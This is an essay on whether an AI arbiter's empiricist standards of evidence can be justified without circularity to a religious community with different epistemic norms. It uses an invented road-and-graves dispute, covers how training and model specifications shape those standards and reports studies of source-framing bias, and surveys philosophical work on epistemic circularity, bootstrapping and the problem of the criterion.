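# Can an AI's standards of correctness be justified without circularity to people with different epistemic norms?

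## The question and a dispute that shows it

Anyone who settles questions of fact for other people, including an artificial intelligence (AI) system, has to treat some things as evidence and leave others out. An AI usually relies on observation, generalisation from past cases and expert agreement. Many communities accept those sources too, but also count a revealed text or an inherited tradition as evidence, sometimes as better evidence. When members of such a community ask why the AI's standard should decide a matter that affects them, the natural replies (it has worked before, careful people rely on it) already use that standard. Philosophers have argued about this kind of circle since antiquity. The problem belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, but it is also political, because people who reject a standard may still have to live with decisions based on it.

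### The hillside

In an invented case, a district council wants to build a road across a hillside where a local religious community believes its founders were buried eleven generations ago. The council's bylaws forbid building over graves, so the route depends on whether the graves exist. The council asks an AI for a finding that will bind both sides. That makes the AI an arbiter, meaning a person or system whose finding on a disputed question binds the parties or strongly affects them.

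Surveyors have gone over the slope with ground-penetrating radar and dug trial trenches wherever the readings were unclear. They found no bones, coffin wood or disturbed soil. The community counters with its oral tradition and its scripture. Its keepers of memory have recited the founders' burial place, each to a successor, in an unbroken line. The scripture, which members hold to be the revealed word of God, contains a passage that places the burial on that slope.

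Members of the community have seen the survey results and accept that the trenches were empty, but they still believe the graves are there. Nobody in the dispute is lying or has misread the radar.

### Norms and systems

An epistemic norm is a rule about what counts as a good reason to believe something, such as "believe what you clearly see". An epistemic system is the whole set of such norms that a person, a community or an AI uses. MacFarlane's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* discusses four norms that the philosopher Paul Boghossian formulated in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Under Observation, if something visually seems to a person to be so, in suitable conditions, the person has prima facie justification for believing it, meaning the justification stands unless something outweighs it. Under Deduction, a person who is justified in believing something is also justified in believing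 whatever it fairly obviously entails. Under Induction, a person who has often enough seen one type of event follow another may believe that it always will. Under Revelation, certain beliefs, including beliefs about the heavens, have prima facie justification because the Bible presents them as the word of God.

The AI settles questions of fact by observation, induction and deduction, and by testimony that it can check by these. Such norms are empiricist standards. Observation covers what the surveyors saw in the trenches and on the radar screen. Induction supports the expectation that these graves would have left traces, because graves of that age did in earlier surveys. Deduction leads from that expectation and the absence of traces to the conclusion that there are no graves. The conclusion is no firmer than the inductive step. The oral tradition counts as testimony under these standards,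 and the AI would give it whatever weight the checks on comparable traditions support.

The community also uses Observation, Induction and Deduction. Its members look before they cross a street and expect a bridge that held yesterday to hold today. But they also accept Revelation, with their own scripture in place of the Bible, and a norm we can call Tradition, which gives prima facie justification to whatever an unbroken line of keepers has handed down about the founders. These two norms change how the shared ones work. MacFarlane points out that someone who accepts Revelation may want many more instances before accepting a generalisation that conflicts with scripture, and may recognise further conditions in which appearances mislead. So the community can accept that radar finds graves in ordinary ground but doubt that it does so on this slope.

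Some norms are derived from others, such as "Trust ground-penetrating radar". If an elder challenges that norm, the surveyors can test the radar in front of him or her at a cemetery where the graves are already mapped. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, gives Boghossian's definition of a fundamental, or basic, norm as one whose correctness does not follow from the correctness of other norms. Observation and Deduction are standard examples. Boghossian doubts that Revelation can be basic for people who also accept the ordinary norms, while MacFarlane and Kusch think that it can. In the hillside case, suppose that Revelation and Tradition are both basic, so that members do not hold them because of a record of success. The cemetery demonstration may then impress the elder without resolving the disagreement.

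### Three questions

People who argue about such a case tend to treat three questions as one. Are the AI's standards justified? Can anyone justify them to the community? May the AI decide the matter anyway?

Being justified means having a belief or standard that is in fact well supported, whether or not anyone can show this to others. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, complained that philosophers often confuse this state with the activity of justifying. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if they have done nothing to prove it. On the hillside, the corresponding question is whether trenches, radar and induction from earlier digs really are good guides to where bodies lie, regardless of who finds them convincing.

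Justifying something to someone means giving them reasons that count as reasons by norms they accept. More exactly, Lynch and Silva (2016) say in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that A gives B a reason just when B, reasoning consistently from B's own principles, would recognise it as a reason. This test is idealised, so neither an elder's refusal to listen nor a clever advertising campaign that wins the elder over shows whether the AI's case succeeds. Lynch and Silva observe that a person may know that sense perception is reliable but be unable to demonstrate it to someone who rejects the premises. Similarly, Kappel (2018) describes in *Higher Order Evidence and Deep Disagreement* how one disputant can be right, and rely on a principle that does lead to the truth, but have no good argument to offer the other.

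Whether the AI may decide is a question about power. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands because of the process that produced them. Neither follows from expertise. Estlund replies to experts who assume otherwise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Mistakes do not automatically cancel authority either. Estlund argues that after a properly conducted trial, the jailer has a duty to keep the convict locked up even if the jury got it wrong, and that trials have this force partly because they tend to get things right.

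The three answers can differ if the hillside case changes slightly. Suppose that the AI's standards are excellent, but that by the community's norms no survey could ever outweigh scripture. The standards are then justified, but nobody can justify them to the community. If both sides had freely agreed beforehand to abide by the finding, the AI could plausibly still decide the dispute. If the council had simply imposed the finding, its accuracy would not settle whether the council may enforce it. Some political philosophers would ask for public reason, meaning reasons that all reasonable people subject to the power could accept.

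Suppose instead that the AI treats an empty trench as conclusive in any soil, and that the soil on this slope is acidic enough to dissolve bone. Suppose also that the community's scripture happens to tell believers to accept the word of surveyors and of anyone who reasons like a surveyor. Members would then have a reason, by their own norms, to accept the AI's standard, but the standard would still be bad.

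### Facts, norms and values

Checking can settle ordinary factual disputes. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of two friends who work out a tip in their heads, one arriving at £6 and the other at £4. They agree on the percentage, so they can get the bill and do the sum again. Parts of the hillside dispute are like this, such as whether the surveyors calibrated the radar, how deep the trenches went, and whether there is really no gap in the line of keepers. Either side could be wrong about these things by its own standards, and further checking would help.

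The parties disagree about whether an unbroken recitation is in itself a reason to believe that bodies lie in a certain place, and about how much a verse of scripture should count against an empty trench. These are disagreements about norms. Philosophers call a dispute a deep disagreement when it rests on conflicting basic norms, so that the parties lack a shared way to settle it. Kappel distinguishes a milder conflict, in which two principles rank methods in a different order, from a harsher one, in which each principle implies that the other's favoured method is unfit for the purpose. Kappel reserves "deep disagreement" mainly for the harsher kind. The hillside dispute is of that kind, but only on matters that concern the founders, since the community would willingly hire the same surveyors to find a water main.

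Facts and norms are not cleanly separated. In Kappel's analysis, an epistemic principle combines an evaluative claim that relying on some practice yields knowledge or justified belief with a factual claim that the practice is reliable. Whether recitation can preserve a location through eleven generations is an empirical question about memory and how keepers train their successors. But the parties would look for the answer in different places. The AI would compare other oral traditions with the results of excavation, and an elder might turn to what scripture promises about the keepers.

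Values become relevant once the council has to act. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, imagines a population of Affirmers and Deniers who disagree about one factual claim and would agree on policy if they agreed on that claim. The hillside dispute is nearly of this kind because a bylaw forbids building over graves. Kappel grants that most real disputes mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about values. One of the paper's examples is resistance to genetically modified crops in the European Union. In a 2010 survey there, 59% of people disagreed that such food was safe for their own and their family's health, although, according to Kappel, no regulator or scientific study had documented a risk.

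The hillside dispute mixes questions of fact with questions of value. An unnecessary detour would waste money, while a road in the wrong place would destroy the founders' graves, so two people who put the same odds on the graves being there can still differ over how sure the council should be before it sends in the diggers. Some members may also hold that the slope deserves protection whether or not anyone is buried there, and a finding about graves has no bearing on that view.

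### The dilemma

Better instruments could settle some of the factual points, and the parties might bargain over the values. The conflict of basic norms is harder to resolve, because defending either side's norms runs into an old argument, which applies to the AI as follows.

1. A defence of a standard offers reasons, and something counts as a reason only under some epistemic norm.
2. A defence of the AI's basic standards therefore relies either on those same standards or on some other norm.
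3. If it relies on those same standards, it is circular, since it takes for granted what it was supposed to establish.
4. If it relies on another norm, that norm needs a defence of its own, and the choice in step 2 returns.
5. A defence that keeps appealing to further norms either goes on without end, comes back to a norm it has already used, or stops at a norm that nobody has defended.
6. A circle, an endless series and an undefended assumption all fail as defences of a standard.
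7. So every defence of the AI's basic standards fails.

Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, traces this pattern of argument to the Greek sceptics. They asked how anyone could settle a dispute over the criterion of truth without an accepted criterion, and how anyone could have one while the dispute was still open. The conclusion in step 7 is about the activity of defending a standard. Philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to the state of being justified.

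Step 3 is supported by Alston's claim, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, that nobody can show that a basic source of belief such as perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without at some point using premises that come from that source. Suppose the AI's operators defend induction to the community by listing the many times it led to true conclusions. They need induction to infer from that list that it will work next time. Their defence uses the rule it is meant to support, which is a different kind of circularity from including the conclusion among the premises.

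The operators might try step 4 instead and appeal to a different norm, such as believing whatever best explains the success of science. An elder can ask what supports that norm, and then what supports the answer. Or the operators might stop giving reasons and declare that inquiry starts with observation and induction. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the main ancient record of these arguments, Sextus Empiricus replies that if one party deserves belief for merely assuming something, a party who assumes the opposite deserves it just as much.

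The same applies to the community. An elder who cites a verse to show that scripture is truthful relies on Revelation, and one who says that the keepers have always vouched for the keepers relies on Tradition. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, Michael Williams explains how relativists use this symmetry. They argue that people with any coherent framework can use it to support itself, so all such frameworks are equally defensible, or equally indefensible. The usual historical example is the quarrel between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether scripture is evidence about the heavens.

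## Where an AI's standards of correctness come from

The AI in the hillside case picked up its empiricist standards over several stages of training, as language models do. Neither the AI nor any single person chose them. Developers make choices about evidence at every stage, often while working on another problem, such as keeping spam out of the data.

### Training texts

Developers first train the model to predict how passages in an enormous collection of text continue. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. Nobody marks the passages as true or false. The model learns from geology papers how geologists argue and from sermons how preachers argue, and it can continue text in either manner. It ends up with the elements of many epistemic systems and little basis for favoring one, except how often each appeared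 in the text.

Developers partly decide how often each standard of correctness appears in the training data. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 in 2020, they kept the web pages that most resembled collections they considered high-quality. They then trained the model on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Wikipedia's editors ask for published sources. An oral recitation passed from one keeper to the next rarely enters such a collection unless an outsider writes it down, and outsiders tend to introduce it with "the community believes that".

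Newer training collections also contain text that earlier models wrote. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. A new model can therefore learn from earlier models' habits of citing and hedging.

### Grading

In the next stage, people compare answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Suppose a grader has to choose between two answers about the hillside. One concludes from the empty trenches that there are no graves, and the other treats the unbroken recitation as some evidence to the contrary. Unless the developer's instructions cover the point, the grader will choose according to their own epistemic norms.

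Graders may not apply any one norm consistently. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, observes that audiences sometimes reward speakers for staying in character and sometimes for speaking against their own interests. A model trained for approval could learn to talk about both without learning when either is a good reason to believe a claim. Loi calls this account plausible but grants that a model's answers alone cannot confirm it.

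Much of the grading is automatic. In arithmetic, a program can compare the final answer with a key. An essay has no key, so developers have a second model score it against a rubric, a list of criteria. According to Marchal and colleagues, rubrics have extended this kind of training to subjects where no automatic check exists. Whoever writes the rubric then decides what counts as evidence. For example, a rubric that gives a point for citing peer-reviewed research would already put the keepers of memory at a disadvantage when the question of graves came up.

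Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) includes an older list of principles for choosing between responses. One principle favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer", and the next favours the one that "least endorses misinformation". To apply both to the hillside case, a grader must already have decided whether the community's claim is a second correct answer or misinformation.

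### An answer key from 2021

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, an influential early benchmark for truthfulness, in 2021. Many of its 817 questions are about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. TruthfulQA counts a claim as true if it describes the literal truth about the real world, and as false if it is true only within a belief system or tradition.

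An elder of the community could accept that definition, because members believe it is literally true that the founders' bodies are in the ground, not true only within their tradition. The definition gives no method for determining which traditional claims are true only within the tradition. TruthfulQA relied on published references for this, often Wikipedia pages. Those references brought empiricist standards into the benchmark, so a good score cannot independently support the same standards.

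### What developers have written down

Some developers publish a description of how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models with one called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely are true. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should aim for this even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. Claude should therefore treat expert consensus as evidence, but disagree with experts when it has good reason.

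The section on honesty doesn't define evidence or sound reasoning. Readers with empiricist standards will hardly notice, because they fill in their own definitions. But an elder who counts recitation as evidence could endorse the same text. In the version online in late November 2026, Askell and colleagues had made only small copy edits to that section.

They list religion among the subjects that often involve "deeply held beliefs where reasonable people disagree". On political and social topics, Claude should be factually accurate and try to represent several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". If the same rule applied to the hillside, its effect would depend on whose agreement counts. Archaeologists looking at the trench data might well all agree, but there would be no consensus if it had to include the community.

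Another passage covers questions asked within a practice. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude may explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the person can ask about tarot's predictive power separately. Similarly, Claude could tell a member of the community where the scripture places the founders. But the council is asking from outside any practice whether there are bodies in the slope, and an arbiter cannot answer that from within one party's framework without taking that party's side.

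Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". They could just as reasonably say this about their approach to evidence. They also say that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines, including on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and may use some of its guidelines mainly in training without publishing them broadly. The ranking of sources that decided a case like the hillside might then be in a document neither party could read.

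OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI reasons that a change of factual stance should be visible, and that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This works well for a believer who asks for answers from within the tradition, but it is more worrying in an arbiter, because the council might write the AI's instructions. OpenAI promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not bind a council that builds its own tool.

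OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an 18 August update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Whether a premise is unsupported depends on the standard of support. Suppose a member asks how the road could avoid the founders' graves. The question presupposes that the graves exist, a premise supported by scripture but not by evidence from the trenches.

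### Proof and testimony

How much these choices matter depends on the subject. In a computer-checked proof, a mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small program checks each step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how much anyone trusts them. People can still ask whether the formal statement captures what they meant in ordinary language, and a few mathematicians reject the principle that every statement is either true or false, which many such proofs use. But even those mathematicians can agree that the theorem follows from the principle, and so could the elders, who accept Deduction like everyone else.

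Loi contrasts verification with testimony. When people can inspect a proof, or an experiment with transparent methods, its source adds no evidence, and a good judge ignores the source. When they cannot inspect the grounds of a claim, it matters who is speaking, what they were in a position to know and what they stood to lose by saying it. Loi's example is a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. The argument is the same whoever makes it, but the institute's support is additional evidence because people would not expect it. On the hillside, a keeper's admission of a gap in the line of recitation would count as evidence for the same reason, if it was genuine.

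Loi argues that most of what AI systems deal with is testimony. In the hillside dispute, the AI relies on the surveyors' report and on what other people wrote about earlier digs. The elders could inspect the open trench themselves, but concluding from an empty trench that there are no graves relies on reports that neither they nor the AI can check in full. The AI trusts the surveyors and the archaeological literature because such reports have held up when people checked them. An elder may reply that the keepers' word has also held up, and the elder and the AI would then disagree about what counts as checking.

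OpenAI instead distinguishes fields like mathematics, where success has objective criteria and intelligence can often replace detailed rules, from questions of value, where intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. The question about the graves does not fit either category. Whether bodies lie in the slope is a matter of fact, and a more intelligent model might estimate the odds better by empiricist standards, but more intelligence would not by itself lead the parties to agree on what would show the estimate to be right.

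### Whether models keep to a standard

A published standard describes how developers want their models to behave, but models don't always follow it. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, an older model, complied with its Model Spec 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, and only a small part of it concerns how models treat evidence. OpenAI gives several reasons for the shortfall, including that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

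Several research groups have studied whether the stated source of a text changes how a model interprets it. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on documents that contradict each other. The prompt's framing of the sources shifted the model's answer by 1.054 nats, a logarithmic unit, while the order of the documents shifted it by 0.265. The wording of a heading above the survey report or the scripture could therefore influence an arbiter's finding.

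Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured four models' agreement with various statements. Loi recounts that one model's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the prompt gave no source and 0% when it attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. It had apparently assessed whether the speaker would have made the statement instead of assessing the statement itself.

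Loi found something similar in an exploratory audit of 26 test runs. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score dropped to 0.60 when the same text was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the model wrote that the position did not fit her party's usual stance. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known as a fiscal conservative, and the model counted the poor fit in the argument's favour. The model also ended one conversation by endorsing the view that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source. These runs are only suggestive because the model usually scored the arguments one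 after another in a single conversation, so earlier scores may have affected later ones.

Loi therefore ran a larger study and registered its design in advance. It used six fixed texts, with two taking opposite positions on each of three topics: US policy towards AI, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Each text appeared under paired sources that, with one exception, Loi chose because they could be expected to disagree. Every rating came from a separate request, so no model saw its earlier scores. Loi collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and from an evaluator called Jev, which applied its own rubric.

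Scoring each text under each source rules out two simple explanations for a gap between the sources that changes from one text to the other. If the model preferred one source by a fixed amount, that source would have the same advantage on both texts. If one text were better, it would score higher under both sources. Even together, these effects would leave the gap the same for both texts.

The gap between the two organisations changed with the argument. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.359 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and 0.639 when it came from College Republicans, a lead of about 0.28 for College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the averages were 0.742 and 0.721, a lead of about 0.02 for CODEPINK. Loi treated a change in the gap of more than 0.05 as notable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded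 that threshold on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev stayed below it on every pair Loi tried with them.

Every text in the study had a named source, so the study cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the other name raised it. Loi did not vary a source's familiarity, credibility and expertise separately from its expected position, and any of these may have contributed. A simple penalty for sources that cross political lines does not fully explain the results, because one model also treated two German organisations from the same side of the debate differently. Loi read the models' written explanations for only five pairs, chosen after the data were collected, and such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its score. The small effects in GPT-4o and Jev do not prove that those systems ignore sources.

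People are also susceptible to such effects, and they do worse than models on one kind of label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people rated fallacious comments as more logical when the label named a human author, or a human working with AI, than when it named an AI or gave no such credit. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between labels. This is compatible with Loi's results, because the name of an anti-war group creates an expectation about which side the author will take, while a label such as "human" or "AI" does not.

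Loi's sources were political and institutional, so we can't tell from the numbers how a model would treat an argument from a scripture or a keeper of memory. But the community could reasonably ask the council whether the AI would rate an elder's point about a real flaw in the radar survey as highly as the same point from a geophysicist. The AI's empiricist standards require equal ratings, since anyone can inspect the flaw. The community could press this complaint without asking the AI to accept Revelation or Tradition. As a remedy, Loi proposes explicit and contestable rules on when a source should matter.

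### Where AI findings already count

On the social network X, volunteers attach notes to posts they consider misleading, and X shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. AI now writes some of these notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI-written notes received higher ratings than human ones, by 0.094 on the study's rating score, after accounting for frequently cited websites and raters' ideology. Human-written notes that linked to posts on X tended to receive higher ratings, but such links made almost no difference for AI-written notes. X decides whether to show a note based on agreement between opposing groups of raters rather than a check against known correct answers, but a small religious community may have few raters in either group.

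AI systems have also begun to review scientific papers, as Marchal and colleagues note. They are used in commercial arbitration too, where a private decision-maker settles a dispute between businesses. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued on documents alone. The parties opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before issuing the award. A builder and a client who disagree about an invoice will usually accept the same kinds of evidence, such as contracts, dated photographs and delivery records. The parties on the hillside don't agree on what counts as evidence about the founders, and the community has not opted in.

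## Epistemic circularity and when it is a fault

The dilemma about the AI's standards relied on the assumption that a circular defence of a standard always fails. Whether such a defence fails depends on where the circularity occurs in it.

### Kinds of circle

In a logically circular argument, the conclusion is also one of the premises. "Radar surveys are reliable, because radar surveys are reliable" is valid, since the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion.

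A rule-circular argument defends a rule of inference by using that rule, as the AI's operators would if they argued that induction has worked so far and will therefore keep working. Lynch and Silva mention a version in which no premise requires induction, so only the step from past to future is circular. Philosophers disagree about whether such arguments are always worthless, and Boghossian defends some of them.

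An epistemically circular argument defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. An example is "my memory is good, because I remember being right about most things". The reasoning may be sound and every premise true. The problem is how the person learned the premises, so an argument can be circular for one person and not for another. A sister who kept a diary of the same events could use it to conclude that her brother's memory is good without relying on his memory.

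Most arguments from a track record are not circular. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, counts such an argument as circular only if nobody has checked its premises using another source, and such cases are rare outside philosophy. When surveyors test their radar at a mapped cemetery, for example, the map provides an independent check. The difficulty arises with sources so fundamental that every check on them also relies on them.

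### Alston's track-record argument

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) uses sense perception as its test case. Calling perception reliable means claiming that it would mostly produce true beliefs in the sorts of situations people normally meet, so worlds run by a deceiving demon don't count. The simplest argument for its reliability is as follows.

1. At one time, one person formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
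2. At another time, another person formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. The list continues through a large and carefully chosen sample, in which, say, 97% of the beliefs are true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Suppose the belief in line 1 is that a goldfinch is outside the kitchen window. To find out whether it is true, someone has to look. A camera could record the scene, but someone would have to look at the photographs, and if a second instrument read them, someone would have to read that instrument. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could work out where a goldfinch must have been, much as astronomers inferred that Neptune existed before they saw it. Scientists would still need observations to develop the theory and to apply it to that garden on that day.

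Arguments from practical success have the same problem. People who trust their senses can predict and control events, and independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But we look to find out whether a prediction came true, and we listen to other observers to find out whether they agree.

Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from it. By this definition, nobody can show that a basic source is reliable without epistemic circularity. The substantive claim is that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic. Alston calls this plausible but does not claim to prove it, and he leaves open whether someone could show by pure reason that the senses are reliable, as Descartes tried to do.

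Alston nevertheless thinks the track-record argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a tree ahead whenever there appears to be one and nothing important suggests otherwise. The person then does not need to have already justified the belief that the senses are reliable. The argument's premises can therefore be justified, and induction can pass their justification on to the conclusion. The person relies on the senses in practice but never uses their reliability as a premise.

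A fortune teller can use the same reasoning. In a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston concedes that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a track-record argument can show that it is. This doesn't help people who ask whether a source is reliable, because they want to separate the sources they can trust from those they can't.

### Vogel's petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel (2000) illustrates the problem with a driver, Roxanne, whose petrol gauge works perfectly, though she has no evidence about whether it does. In Barnett's version (2013, *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*), she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She puts the two together and infers that the gauge is correct. The next day it reads "¼" and she reasons in the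 same way. After ten days she has ten matches and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. If the needle had been stuck, she would still have recorded ten matches. Bondy adds that real drivers are in a better position, because they notice the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill up. Roxanne has to ignore such clues for the example to work.

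Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and so is her gauge, although she doesn't know that the gauge is. Each time she reads it, she reliably deduces that the reading matches the actual level. Induction from a good sample of these matches is reliable too. So under reliabilism, reading the gauge repeatedly is enough to give her a justified belief that it is reliable. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping.

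Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that blaming the inductive step in Roxanne's reasoning is not enough. If she knew in advance that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could reach the conclusion from a single reading by deduction alone.

Titelbaum instead blames the design of her investigation. In what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation, a person starts without justification for some claim, knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true, and knows that it will not justify the opposite conclusion if the claim is false. In one example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. Even if the stories are true, listening to them can't justify the king's belief. According to Titelbaum, a correct theory of justification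 should not permit such investigations, apart from a few odd cases involving memory loss and the like.

Barnett places the mistake earlier. Suppose Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes. In Barnett's view, Raymond would have been just as wrong to trust the stranger about anything else, such as the way to the harbour. In the same way, Roxanne went wrong on the first morning, when she believed the tank was full.

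### Cohen's principle and the problem of the criterion

Stewart Cohen proposed in 2002 that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable, a principle known as KR. On that first morning, Roxanne doesn't know that her gauge is reliable, so under KR it can't give her knowledge of what is in the tank.

Cohen argues that any theory without this principle makes some knowledge too easy to get. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses a table that looks red. If the table's look is enough for someone to know that it is red, that person can infer that it is not a white table under red lights without ever having checked the lights.

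Cohen's principle does not specify which piece of knowledge must come first. Perhaps Roxanne gains both at once on the tenth day, when her beliefs about the dial, the tank and the gauge fit together. The philosopher James Van Cleve points out that she would still be following the same steps, so the knowledge would be no harder to get. To keep it from being easy, we have to strengthen the principle so that before she can learn anything from the gauge, she must know independently of its readings that it is reliable.

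That is reasonable for a petrol gauge. Applied to every source, however, the stronger principle leads to the problem of the criterion, which the Greek sceptics raised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it as a clash between two claims:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs from it are true.

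Each kind of knowledge requires the other first. Checking one source against another only postpones the problem. The surveyors can check the radar against the trenches, but then they rely on their eyes. They can check their eyes against touch or colleagues' reports, but by claim 1 they would first have to know that touch or testimony is reliable. People have a limited number of sources, so they eventually return to one they have already used. This is a logical circle, and it is worse than Roxanne's because nobody can acquire the knowledge needed to start. The rule meant to prevent her easy knowledge therefore leaves everyone with no knowledge.

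Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, calls the choice over Cohen's principle "a great dilemma for epistemologists". One way out is to reject claim 2. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that we know by common sense, without inference, that our faculties are reliable. But by claim 1, we would first need to know that common sense is reliable. Wright has argued elsewhere that people have an unearned entitlement to take such things for granted.

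### Replies that accept some circularity

Most philosophers who face a choice between easy knowledge and none prefer easy knowledge. According to *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025), this preference is tempting because, if a method is legitimate, it seems that someone should be able to use it to certify itself.

Reliabilists hold that a reliable source can justify a belief even if the person has no justified belief that the source is reliable. Alston defends this view by arguing that a stricter requirement leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that a visual experience can justify a belief only if the person also has a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. The experience and the extra belief now form a new basis, and by the same reasoning the person would need a justified belief that this new basis is reliable, and so on. To end the regress, it has to be enough at some point that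 a condition holds, whether or not the person is justified in believing that it makes beliefs reliable. Alston sees no reason not to end it at the first step, where it is enough that the visual experience is reliable.

Richard Fumerton finds the result absurd. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, and concluded that any theory that allows it is false. Bondy agrees that the argument fails but thinks reliabilists can agree too, because drawing conclusions from circular track records is itself an unreliable way to form beliefs, even when the source is reliable. Tea-leaf readers and people who trust their gut over the evidence could also use circular track records to support their methods.

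This reply depends on how broadly we describe Roxanne's method. "Trusting circular arguments about any source at all" is clearly unreliable, but "trusting circular arguments about sense perception" might never mislead anyone. Hilary Kornblith makes the related point that if Roxanne somehow used such arguments only for gauges that work, her use of them would be reliable. Bondy responds that the credit would then belong to her and not to the argument, just as Wayne Gretzky could play well with a bad hockey stick without making it a good one. That seems right about the argument, but reliabilists can still hold that Roxanne's belief is justified.

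Ernest Sosa tries to satisfy Cohen's principle by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief that comes from a competence, such as good eyesight. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own competences as reliable. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reflective Knowledge* explains, something is missing if a person has animal knowledge of a fact but, when asked whether they know it, can only answer "Maybe I do and maybe I don't". Sosa thinks people can use what they have learned by sight to build a view of how eyes work, and that this view turns their animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. The principle then holds for reflective knowledge.

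Cohen and Van Cleve object that Roxanne could gain reflective knowledge in the same way just by reading her gauge. The gauge works, so it gives her animal knowledge of what is in the tank. Ten readings give her animal knowledge that the gauge is reliable, and once she has a coherent view of the gauge, she has reflective knowledge as well.

Michael Bergmann holds that circularity is harmless until the source of the beliefs is in doubt. Someone who has never had reason to question their colour vision may use it to confirm that it works. But if they come to believe that it is unreliable, or suspend judgment after considering the matter, the doubt undermines every belief they have formed by looking at colours, and they have no premises left with which to remove it. This explains why, as Reid says, it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

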